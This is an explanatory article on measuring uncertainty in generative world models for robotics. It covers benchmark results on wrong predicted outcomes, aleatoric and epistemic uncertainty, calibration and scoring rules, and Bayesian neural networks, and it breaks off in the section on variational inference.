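# Uncertainty quantification for generative world models: Bayesian neural networks, conformal prediction and the alternatives

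## Generative world models and how they go wrong

A generative world model samples possible futures of an environment, given past observations and usually the actions an agent is about to take. Most current ones produce video. For example, given a camera frame and a list of arm movements, a model generates a video of what those movements would do. Uncertainty quantification measures how far to trust each prediction. The two classical methods are Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over a network's parameters instead of one fixed set of values, and conformal prediction, which uses past errors to build a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Both are hard to apply to a model with billions of parameters whose output is a video.

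An example from robotics shows why such a measure is useful. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded a robot trying to grasp a piece of fruit and missing. They then gave a world model the first camera frame and the exact arm movements from the recording, and had it predict the video. The predicted video looks convincing, but it wrongly shows the robot grasping the fruit.

Researchers call this hallucination, meaning that a generated output looks plausible but does not match what happens or what is true. The plausibility makes the error hard to notice. An engineer who saw the fruit dissolve into a smear would have thrown the prediction away, but a clean picture of a successful grasp gives the engineer no reason to, and a program that takes the video as input is even less likely to reject it.

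### What people use them for

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, give a general form for such a model, which in lighter notation is

$$p_\theta(o', s', r \mid s, a)$$

Here $s$ is a summary of the present situation, $a$ is the action, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The model predicts the next observation $o'$, the situation one step later $s'$, and a reward $r$ (a number for how well the task is going). The expression is a probability distribution over what comes next, and a generated video is one draw from it. To predict further ahead, the model repeatedly takes its own prediction as the next input. The resulting predicted future is called a rollout.

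Planning is the most direct use of a world model. A program proposes several sequences of actions, rolls each one out in the model, and carries out the sequence whose predicted future looks best. That future may look best because the model has made an error in the plan's favour. The gains can be large. In October 2026 AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun chairs, released H-JEPA, which raised the success rate of planning in simulated mazes from 18% to 73%, according to *世界模型* (2026), an overview in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). H-JEPA predicts compressed representations, an approach LeCun offers as an alternative to generating pixels, but planners use both kinds of model in much the same way.

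Engineers also use world models as simulated environments for training a robot's policy, the program that turns observations into actions. *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026) gives the usual reason, that training in the real world is slow, expensive and possibly dangerous. The idea goes back at least to 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could learn entirely within simulations generated by a neural network.

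The model can also stand in for the robot when a finished policy is tested. The video-generation company Runway runs policies inside its world model and compares the results with what the same policies do in reality. Its *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95. That is a strong result for ranking policies, but many individual rollouts could still be wrong, which matters to a planner that relies on a single rollout to move an arm. Errors in single runs can cancel out in an average, and a correlation stays high even if the model overestimates every policy's performance by the same amount.

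### One prediction, step by step

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, a family of open-weight models released in June 2026, is a convenient example because the company has published how the models work. They make a prediction as follows.

1. **Compression.** A component called a tokenizer shrinks the video. It merges every four frames into one and every block of 32 by 32 pixels into a single token, a short list of numbers. At 832 by 480 pixels, four frames come down from about 1.6 million pixels to 390 tokens. These tokens live in the model's latent space, the compressed numerical representation in which it does its predicting.
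2. **Actions.** The robot's movements become tokens too. Each one describes the change between one latent frame and the next: how far the gripper travelled, how it turned, how wide it stands open.
3. **Generation.** The model lines up the clean tokens of the past frames, the action tokens, and a block of random noise where the future frames belong. A large neural network then removes the noise over several passes. Cosmos 3 learns this by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method behind most image generators. In training, NVIDIA mixes noise into the latents of real videos, and the network learns which direction leads from the mixture back towards the clean latent.
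4. **Decoding.** A decoder turns the finished latents back into pixels.
5. **Feedback.** The last predicted frame, or a handful of recent ones, becomes the new history, and the next round begins.

Different starting noise can lead to a different future, so the same model can be run many times on the same question to sample possible outcomes. Denoising is meant to produce a clean picture, regardless of how much information the training data contained about the situation. A gripper that will certainly hold and one that might well slip can therefore both appear in crisp video.

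The fifth step is where errors build up. During training, the history frames are usually real recordings. In a rollout they are the model's own output, slightly off, and the next prediction starts from there. Suppose each round adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and stretches whatever error it inherited by a factor of at most $L$. After $n$ rounds the error can be as large as

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

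If $L$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total stays bounded. At exactly 1, the errors add up to $200\,\varepsilon$ after 200 rounds. At 1.02, the bound after 200 rounds is more than $2{,}500\,\varepsilon$. Physical contact can push $L$ above 1, because a centimetre's error in the gripper's position can determine whether it picks up a piece of fruit or leaves it on the table. A two-minute video at 30 frames a second would take about 220 rounds in the configuration of Cosmos 3 that Duan and colleagues tested, which generates 16 frames at a time from a single earlier frame. Zidan and colleagues list compounding error among the field's persistent problems.

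Some of these systems are built at foundation-model scale, which means roughly a billion parameters or more, training on broad data, and reuse for many tasks. Cosmos 3 comes in versions with 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. Praxis-1, which predicts video and robot actions together, has 27 billion, according to Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026). These systems also have markets outside robotics. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, announced in October (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026), simulates interactive worlds in real time, with sound.

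A language model can also serve as a world model. Asked what will happen if the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of a pear, it returns a sampled future in words, which can be fluent and wrong in the same way as the video. Zidan and colleagues therefore put language-only world models in a separate category.

### Checking predictions against a real robot

Tests of world models have mostly measured only the quality of the prediction. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots and world models. Of these, 43 score predictions or generated video without executing anything, and only four turn a prediction into action and score the result. A generated video can score well on realism and general physical plausibility while showing something that did not happen.

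WorldOracle, the benchmark the missed grasp came from, compares each prediction with a recording of the same actions in the real world. Duan and colleagues, most of them at the robot maker AgiBot and at NVIDIA, collected 335 episodes: 160 with AgiBot's G2 robot, 75 with a two-armed robot called YAM and 100 with human hands. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers, chosen to cover rigid, soft, liquid and hinged things. In 60 of the G2 episodes, a trained policy drove the robot. In the others, people operated the robots or used their own hands. These human-controlled episodes last about two minutes each and contain many attempts, about 40% of which fail on purpose to expose models that have learned to predict success.

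Each world model gets the first frame and the whole recorded sequence of actions, and has to produce the rest. Duan and colleagues then score the result from 0 to 100 on these measures:

- *Physical state correctness* concerns outcomes. A vision-language model (GPT-5.5) looks at the last real frame of each attempt and writes short statements that are true of it, such as that the banana is on the table. It then judges whether each statement also holds in the predicted frame.
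- *Interaction spatial alignment* concerns position. Software finds the arm and the handled object in the predicted frame and measures how far they sit from their real places. An offset of up to 30 pixels costs nothing, one of 150 pixels or more scores zero, and doubtful matches lower the score further.
- *Key interaction area fidelity* compares the appearance of the arm and the object with the real footage and ignores the background.
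- *Multi-view action coherence* applies only to models that generate several camera views at once, and checks the arm's position in all of them.

These scores match human judgement fairly well. When 119 people compared pairs of predictions with the real footage, their choices agreed with the scores 88% to 93% of the time.

The researchers tested seven models. They fine-tuned five of them for the robots, using 1,779 new training episodes for the G2 and a public dataset for YAM. They tested three models on the human hands without fine-tuning them for that task. The table gives the average of the first three measures over the first 30 seconds and over the complete episode.

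| Model | Parameters | AgiBot G2 | YAM | Human hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 0.7 billion | 49.2 → 35.0 | 52.1 → 40.8 | – |
| Ctrl-World | 1.5 billion | 49.6 → 30.4 | 48.6 → 26.2 | – |
| DreamDojo | 2 billion | 50.6 → 27.1 | 53.8 → 32.0 | – |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 2 billion | 73.9 → 63.3 | 65.8 → 51.2 | – |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 16 billion | 54.0 → 26.6 | 59.2 → 37.8 | 34.5 → 17.0 |
| OSCAR | 2 billion | – | – | 42.7 → 27.6 |
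| JointControlVideo | 14 billion | – | – | 44.4 → 29.4 |

Every model gets worse over time, and those that do well early don't always do well later. On the G2, Cosmos 3 stays ahead of everything except GE-Sim 2.0 for the first minute, then drops so fast that IRASim, with less than a twentieth of its parameters, overtakes it at 70 seconds. GE-Sim 2.0 holds up best. Its input images have the gripper's planned path drawn on them, which may well help, but it also started from a version trained on the G2's predecessor, the AgiBot G1. Its lead over the next best model in the first 30 seconds is about 20 points on the G2 but under 7 on YAM. Because the models differ in architecture, memory and training data, we can't tell from the table what made the difference, or conclude that size is useless.

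The models predict the position of the robot's arm much better than that of the object it is handling, though the user usually wants to know about the object. In the first 30 seconds on the human-operated G2 episodes, Cosmos 3 scores 89.4 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the object's, while IRASim scores 78.8 and 29.1. Duan and colleagues found the same gap in every model, on every robot and with human hands. The gap makes sense because the list of actions nearly specifies the arm's path, whereas the object's path depends on contact, friction and grip, which the model has to infer.

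A rollout can follow the arm closely and still get the result wrong, so smooth or accurate arm motion is not a reliable sign that the rollout can be trusted. In one drawer-pulling episode, the predicted arm motion scores 80.8 for alignment, but the outcome score is zero because the predicted video leaves a green drawer open when all the drawers are actually shut. In another prediction, the gripper correctly ends up holding a yellow towel (100 for outcome), although the arm and towel follow a largely invented path (9.7 for alignment).

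GE-Sim 2.0 gets an outcome score of 72.5 on the G2 in the first 30 seconds and the other four models get between 51 and 56, but this does not mean that those four predict half of all attempts correctly. In the fruit task, GPT-5.5 writes a statement for every fruit whose position it can make out, including fruit that nobody touched, and a model earns points for keeping the untouched fruit in place. That may be part of why JointControlVideo's outcome score on human hands barely changes between the first 30 seconds (55.5) and the full episode (56.3), while its alignment score falls from 57.2 to 23.8. Duan and colleagues interpret the same numbers more favorably, as a sign that coarse physical plausibility persists over long horizons.

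WorldOracle covers only four tabletop tasks, which limits what it can establish. Its actions are also fixed in advance, so it measures how accurate predictions are but not how much relying on them would harm a planner. Still, it is hard to dispute the basic finding that current world models, including a 16-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the same robot, often show the wrong thing happening to the object.

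An average score measures how much error to expect over many predictions, but it cannot identify the rollout with the phantom grasp. The models' outputs are little help, since six of the seven produce only video. GE-Sim 2.0 also estimates the robot's joint state and the reward, a measure of how well the task is going, but it does not indicate when the reward estimate may be wrong. In the fruit example, the real gripper exposed the mistake. A planner has to decide before the gripper moves, so it needs the model to signal when a prediction should not be trusted.

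## What an uncertainty estimate claims: randomness, ignorance and calibration

Suppose a planner requests a rollout of a grasp on a pear and gets a video and the number 0.7. The pear may be slippery, so that grasps like this one succeed 70% of the time however much data the model is trained on. Or the training data may include too few pears to predict the outcome, and more recordings would move the number towards 0 or 1. The number might also mean that 70% of such videos turn out to be accurate. A planner should react differently in each case, so it matters what the estimate means and how it can be checked.

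### Randomness and ignorance

Researchers call uncertainty *aleatoric*, from the Latin word for dice, when it comes from randomness that more training data would not remove. They call it *epistemic*, from the Greek word for knowledge, when it comes from what the model has not learned. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads, but a dictionary would remove only their uncertainty about the word.

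A single probability can't show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a fair coin with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both. To tell them apart, one has to keep several plausible models and look at their predictions separately. A posterior over a network's weights makes this possible.

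The usual way to split the total uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. An outcome with probability $p$ has an entropy of $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits, which is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and zero when the outcome is certain either way. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the standard decomposition, where $y$ is the outcome and $\theta$ is one plausible model:

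$$\underbrace{H[y]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the entropies of the models' individual predictions. The difference is the mutual information between outcome and model, which measures how much more predictable the outcome would become, on average, if we learned which model was right. The following values are for two equally plausible models that predict whether a grasp will succeed.

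| Model A | Model B | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in the top three rows, so a planner given only the average could not distinguish them. The bottom row is worrying because when both models predict a successful grasp, the decomposition gives zero uncertainty of either kind, even if the real gripper misses. Every term comes from the models' predictions, so the decomposition can't reflect a mistake that all of them share.

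Variance is often easier to handle than entropy for quantities such as the position of a fruit. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the corresponding split for variance, in which the average of the models' variances is aleatoric and the variance of their mean predictions is epistemic. If one model predicts the fruit at 10 cm and another at 14 cm, each with a variance of 1 cm², the total variance is 5 cm², of which 4 cm² is epistemic.

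### Cases that do not fit

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. Haußmann and colleagues say the same of dice, but not of radioactive decay, which standard quantum mechanics treats as random no matter how detailed the model is.

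World models mostly deal with the kind of randomness found in dice. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) simulated a double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, from a single starting position, varying the starting angles by about half a degree, which is too little for a video model to detect in one frame. The side on which the outer weight hung was almost fully determined for roughly the first second, but close to a coin flip three to five seconds in. The randomness therefore depends on the camera's resolution and on how far ahead the model has to predict.

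*JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. A friction sensor in the gripper could therefore turn some aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty.

Measured by mutual information, the coin of unknown bias has about 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, out of a total entropy of 1 bit. The two models that predict 1 and 0 have a full bit of epistemic uncertainty. Not everyone accepts that ordering. Under axioms that Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, epistemic uncertainty falls as the set of plausible models shrinks. As Kirchhof and colleagues explain, a learner with only two candidates left would then have almost none, and the coin that could have any bias would have the most. Other researchers measure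 epistemic uncertainty by the distance from the training data, so it depends on how many similar cases the model has seen. Mutual information seems the most useful of these definitions for a planner, because two remaining models can still disagree about whether the gripper will hold the fruit.

The uncertainty caused by a vague request fits neither category well. In *How Confident are Video Models?*, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) count a prompt such as "a cat doing something" as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because training the video model on more data would not reveal which cat video the user wants. But the user could explain that in one sentence, so Kirchhof and colleagues treat missing information in a request as a separate kind of uncertainty and argue that a system should respond by asking for it. A world model largely avoids this problem when its input is exact arm movements,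 but not when it is an instruction such as "put the fruit away".

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, goes further and proves that two common commitments contradict each other. One is that epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual information, and the other is that it vanishes with more training data. Translated into grasping, the counterexample runs like this:

1. A hidden property of the gripper decides whether it can hold wet fruit. Both possibilities are equally likely.
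2. All the training data shows dry fruit, where each grasp succeeds or fails like a fair coin toss, whatever the hidden property is.
3. Asked about wet fruit, the best the model can do is 0.5. The whole bit is mutual information, because anyone who knew the hidden property could predict the outcome perfectly.
4. A million more recordings of dry fruit would leave that bit untouched, but a single attempt with wet fruit would remove it.

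Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. If a small fraction $\eta$ of the training data does show wet fruit, learning becomes possible, but the number of examples needed grows as $1/\eta$.

Young concedes that most practitioners would say "reducible" always meant reducible by *some* data, but argues that many systems treat high epistemic uncertainty as a reason to collect more of the same kind of data. This seems right, and it matters for robots, whose training data often comes from a few laboratories and a few kinds of object.

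It is also unclear whether the two kinds can be estimated separately in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from a wide range of methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Estimates that rank inputs almost identically carry almost the same information. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) offers evidence that this overlap is avoidable. Its method trains each estimate with separate parameters and a separate target, prediction error for one and label ambiguity for the other. This substantially reduced the correlation on five benchmarks without hurting predictions. However, the method needs data on ambiguity, such as disagreement among human annotators. A recording of a grasp doesn't provide this, because it shows one outcome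 and not how likely the other was.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would drop the aleatoric-epistemic distinction as an organising idea, because researchers have used the two terms for too many different quantities. They instead define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects after choosing the best action under its current beliefs. This gives variance if the loss is squared error, and entropy if it is logarithmic. How much of this uncertainty is reducible depends on what data will arrive and how the model learns from it. Kirchhof and colleagues still find the two terms useful for conveying a rough intention, provided that authors define them each time.

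### Calibration and scoring rules

None of these quantities shows whether a model deserves trust, since a model can be confidently wrong. Judging that requires comparing the model's confidence with what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen 80% of the time.

The standard measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by their stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$ in bin $b$:

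$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{frequency}_b-\text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Suppose a model gives 50 grasps a confidence of 0.9 and 40 of them succeed, then gives another 50 a confidence of 0.6 and 30 succeed. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.05. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.1.

A low calibration error is easy to get. Suppose that 60% of all attempts succeed, roughly the share in WorldOracle's human-controlled episodes. A forecaster that gives every attempt 0.6 has a calibration error of zero, but it does not separate good predictions from bad, since the phantom grasp gets the same 0.6 as everything else. Its forecasts lack *sharpness*, the tendency to move away from the base rate towards 0 and 1. Sharpness is not enough on its own, because a forecaster that always answers 1 is perfectly sharp but wrong about the 40%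 of attempts that fail.

A proper scoring rule takes account of both. It is a loss that is lowest on average when the forecaster reports its true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true frequency is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the average score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

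When an event's true frequency is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24, and a forecast of 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.28. The 0.24 comes from the spread of the outcomes themselves, and the extra 0.04 comes from the wrong forecast. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the same split holds for a family of scoring rules.

Some reasonable-looking losses lack this property. If an event has probability 0.6 and the loss is the absolute difference instead of the squared one, predicting 0.6 gives an average loss of 0.48, while predicting 1 gives only 0.40. Training on this loss would therefore make a model overconfident.

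The table compares four forecasters on a set of attempts, 60% of which succeed. One forecaster can sort the attempts into two halves, with success rates of 90% and 30%.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every attempt | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 for every attempt | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for the better half, 0.3 for the other | 0 | 0.15 |
| 1 for each success, 0 for each failure | 0 | 0 |

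Calibration error can't distinguish the last three, but the Brier score ranks them by how informative they are. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also a proper scoring rule, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses both losses to train confidence estimates for video.

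The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes, such as how far the fruit moves. It is the Brier score of the forecast "at most $x$ centimetres", integrated over all values of $x$.

### Testing the odds of sampled futures

A world model that samples futures makes a probability forecast even if it never outputs a number. If eight of ten rollouts show a successful grasp, the forecast is an 80% chance of success. Testing such forecasts directly requires scenes whose true odds are known. CaliBench, by researchers at the world-model company Odyssey, uses nine such scenes, including a die, a deck of cards, a roulette wheel, a ball at a fork and a person at a T-junction.

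Sadeghi and colleagues gave six image-to-video models the same starting frame and prompt 32 times, changing only the random seed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, identified the outcome of each video and agreed with human reviewers on 152 of 162 videos. The researchers then computed the total variation distance, which is the share of a model's probability that would have to move to other outcomes to match the correct distribution.

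The die landed on the same face in all 32 videos from Google's Veo 3.1, which gives a distance of 0.83. All 32 of Veo's walkers also turned the same way at the junction, while the walkers in Runway's Gen-4.5 videos split almost evenly. Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos to test, 28 were significantly miscalibrated, including all six models on the die. The other 16 may also be miscalibrated, since 32 videos are enough to reveal only large deviations. On the double pendulum, no model produced more than three usable videos.

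The most common fault was bunching on a few outcomes, but varied outcomes can still occur at the wrong rates. On an animated board where a ball falls through pegs, ByteDance's SeeDance 2.0 sent too many balls to the far left, where they should rarely land. Standard measures of video quality miss this kind of error because they either score each video separately or compare whole datasets in a neural network's feature space, which doesn't show the probabilities of different outcomes for a single scene.

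Part of the cause may be a setting called classifier-free guidance, which makes the output follow the prompt more closely. On the one model where users can adjust it, lowering it reduced the bunching but also produced fewer usable videos.

In the die test, a planner that treated the share of Veo's rollouts showing an outcome as its probability would have been certain of the result and usually wrong. CaliBench covers only clips of a few seconds showing textbook games of chance, without robot actions, so its numbers don't carry over to grasping. Still, it would be surprising if models that can't reproduce the odds of a fair die got the odds right for whether a pear will slip. Those odds are harder to check, because nobody knows their true values and each real scene happens only once.

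### What counts as a correct video

The alternative is to attach a confidence to each prediction, compare each prediction with one recording, and assess calibration over many predictions. This requires deciding whether each prediction was correct. The answer is obvious for a die roll, but no generated video will match a recording exactly, so someone has to choose an error measure and a threshold for counting a prediction as correct.

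Mei, Yin and colleagues define accuracy in latent space. They call an element of the generated latent accurate if it differs from the corresponding element of the real video's latent by at most $\varepsilon$. A confidence of 0.9 then means that 90% of the elements given that confidence should be accurate. If $\varepsilon$ is large enough, nearly every element counts as accurate, and a forecaster that always answers 0.99 can look both calibrated and sharp. One version of their method lets the user set $\varepsilon$ after training, which at least makes the choice of threshold visible.

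Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar avoid the threshold. They argue that expected calibration error suits questions with discrete answers, and propose Kendall's rank correlation instead. It compares tasks in pairs and counts how often the one with higher uncertainty also has lower accuracy. This tests only the ordering, although they call it a measure of calibration. Halving every confidence would leave the correlation unchanged, so it can't verify that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It also still requires a measure of accuracy, and each of the available measures leaves out something different.

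**Pixel measures** compare the pictures themselves. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) uses the average squared difference between pixels, and structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. Both take little compute once the video is decoded. However, a fruit 60 pixels across fills less than 1% of an 832 by 480 frame, so a model can show it on the table instead of in the gripper and still match almost everything else. Squared error also favors blurred predictions. If the fruit is equally likely to end up in either place, a blend of the two pictures scores better on average than a sharp picture of one. LPIPS, which compares features from an image-recognition network, is closer to human perception but still measures appearance.

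**Latent measures** avoid the computation needed for decoding. Mei, Yin and colleagues found that latent error had a correlation of −0.54 with SSIM and 0.73 with LPIPS, where a lower score means a closer match. They also report 0.83 for PSNR, but they write that this correlation should be negative, so the sign is probably a slip. They take the agreement as support for the latent measure. It also calls for caution, because an error measure that tracks picture quality may likewise fail to reflect where the fruit went. A latent distance also has no physical unit, and the same $\varepsilon$ can mean something else under another tokenizer.

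**Semantic measures** compare meaning. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar compared four measures, and CLIP, a network that places images with similar content close together, did best. Its score fell reliably as prompts became vaguer, while SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS showed no significant relationship. But the comparison used only ten tasks and ranked them by how vague the prompt was, so it is weak evidence about robots following exact commands. WorldOracle's written statements about where each object ended up are closer to what a planner needs, but they can miss errors along the way when the final result is right, as with the yellow towel. The judge also makes errors, and one that disagrees with people on 6% of videos, as in CaliBench, is too inaccurate to verify a claim of 99% confidence.

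The score can also change from one training run to the next. In *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025) trained 30 small diffusion models on the same toy data, changing only the random starting point, and the quality of the results varied noticeably. Repeating this experiment with a 16-billion-parameter video model would be very expensive, so a calibration result for such a model will often rest on a single run.

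Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that uncertainty should follow from the decision, which offers a way to choose among the measures. A planner that needs the fruit in the gripper should use the probability of that outcome, and one that has to keep the arm clear of a person should use an error in centimetres. A confidence in the latent representation can't replace either measure until someone has shown how it relates to them.

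## Bayesian neural networks and their cost with billions of parameters

Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty requires several plausible models, but ordinary training produces only one. A Bayesian neural network instead assigns a probability to every possible setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It predicts by averaging the predictions from all these settings, and settings that fit the training data better count for more.

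The calculation starts from a *prior* $p(w)$, the plausibility of each weight setting $w$ before any data arrive. The *likelihood* $p(D\mid w)$ is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The prediction for an outcome $y$, given an input $x$, is then

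$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a neural network, so practitioners draw $M$ weight settings from the posterior and average their predictions.

For example, suppose three models put the probability $p$ of successfully grasping a pear at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and all three are equally plausible at first. The robot then tries four pears and grasps three successfully. The likelihoods, $p^3(1-p)$, are 0.0064, 0.0625 and 0.1024, so the posterior probabilities are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.60, and the predicted probability of success for the next pear is 0.67. The models still disagree, so part of the uncertainty is epistemic. After 300 successes in 400 attempts, the 0.8 model would hold practically all the probability and the epistemic part would almost vanish, even though none of the models matches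 the observed rate of 0.75.

Choosing a prior is harder for a network with billions of weights because nobody knows what an individual weight does. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) points out that this rules out informative priors, so researchers usually use a Gaussian centred on zero. The choice of prior may matter less than it seems. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues replaced the Gaussian prior of a text classifier with two alternatives, and its accuracy stayed between 86.3% and 86.9%. They conclude that a network's architecture affects which functions are plausible more than the prior on its weights does.

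Diffusion models also complicate the likelihood, because calculating the exact probability that such a model gives to an image is usually infeasible (Berry, Brando and Meger, 2024, *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*). Bayesian versions therefore replace the likelihood with the training loss, which measures errors in removing noise. The posterior of a diffusion world model depends on this substitute even before any other approximation.

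### The argument that large models need it

In *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and 23 colleagues (2024) argue for applying Bayesian methods to the largest models, on the grounds that epistemic uncertainty matters more as networks grow. When a network has far more weights than the data can determine, many settings of those weights fit the data equally well but may give different predictions for an unfamiliar input. A system that detects these differences can refer the decision to a person or ask for more data.

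They also expect the method to help where data are scarce, as in fine-tuning, which is probably the best argument for using it in robotics. Duan and colleagues adapted their world models to the AgiBot G2 with only 1,779 new episodes, which must leave much uncertain about how objects behave in that robot's grippers. Unlike conformal prediction, a Bayesian model also doesn't need exchangeability, the condition that reordering the calibration and test cases doesn't change their joint probability. Successive frames of a rollout violate this condition.

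In January 2024, Papamarkou and colleagues asked two chatbots whether the formula for sulphuric acid stood for osmium tetroxide. Bing Chat said yes with 100% confidence and Llama 2 with 90%. This shows overconfidence, but it doesn't show that a posterior over the weights would have fixed it. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that few people had tried Bayesian methods on language models. They also set the demanding standard that measuring uncertainty should take no more computation than ordinary prediction, because otherwise the computing power might be better used to make the model more accurate.

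### Sampling the posterior almost exactly

The most faithful way to draw weights from the posterior is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape in which low ground stands for high posterior probability. To produce one sample, the algorithm

1. gives the particle a push in a random direction;
2. follows its path in many tiny steps, computing the slope of the landscape from the entire training set at each step;
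3. accepts the end point as the next sample or stays where it was, with odds that correct for the finite size of the steps.

If Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs for long enough, its samples follow the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues used it in 2021 to study the posterior of a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 small images. They set the length of each path to $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5, this length is about 0.702, so one sample takes 70,248 steps of size 0.00001. Each step requires a pass through the training set, and they drew 290 samples in each of three runs, which took about 61 million passes spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips.

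The researchers intended this as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not as a practical method. The table shows how those methods compared. The distance is the total variation between a method's class probabilities and those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, averaged over the test images. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo itself, the distance is measured between one run and the other two.

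| Method | Accuracy | Distance | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

On clean images, averaging over the posterior clearly beats a single network. On images corrupted by noise, blur and the like, the near-exact posterior loses this advantage and does worse than every approximation that needs less compute, so a more exact posterior doesn't always improve predictions on unfamiliar input.

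Langevin dynamics, in the second row, resembles ordinary training. It computes each step from a small batch of data and adds random noise, so the weights keep moving around the posterior instead of settling. This avoids a full pass through the data at every step, but the method is biased because it skips the correction in step 3. It still took 10,000 passes here. Developers of video models don't have the compute for anywhere near that many, let alone 70,000 passes for one sample.

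### Four cheaper approximations

Variational inference turns the search for the posterior into an optimisation problem. It takes a simple distribution $q(w)$, usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight, and adjusts those means and variances to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. Each training step draws random weights $w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, computes the loss and updates $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

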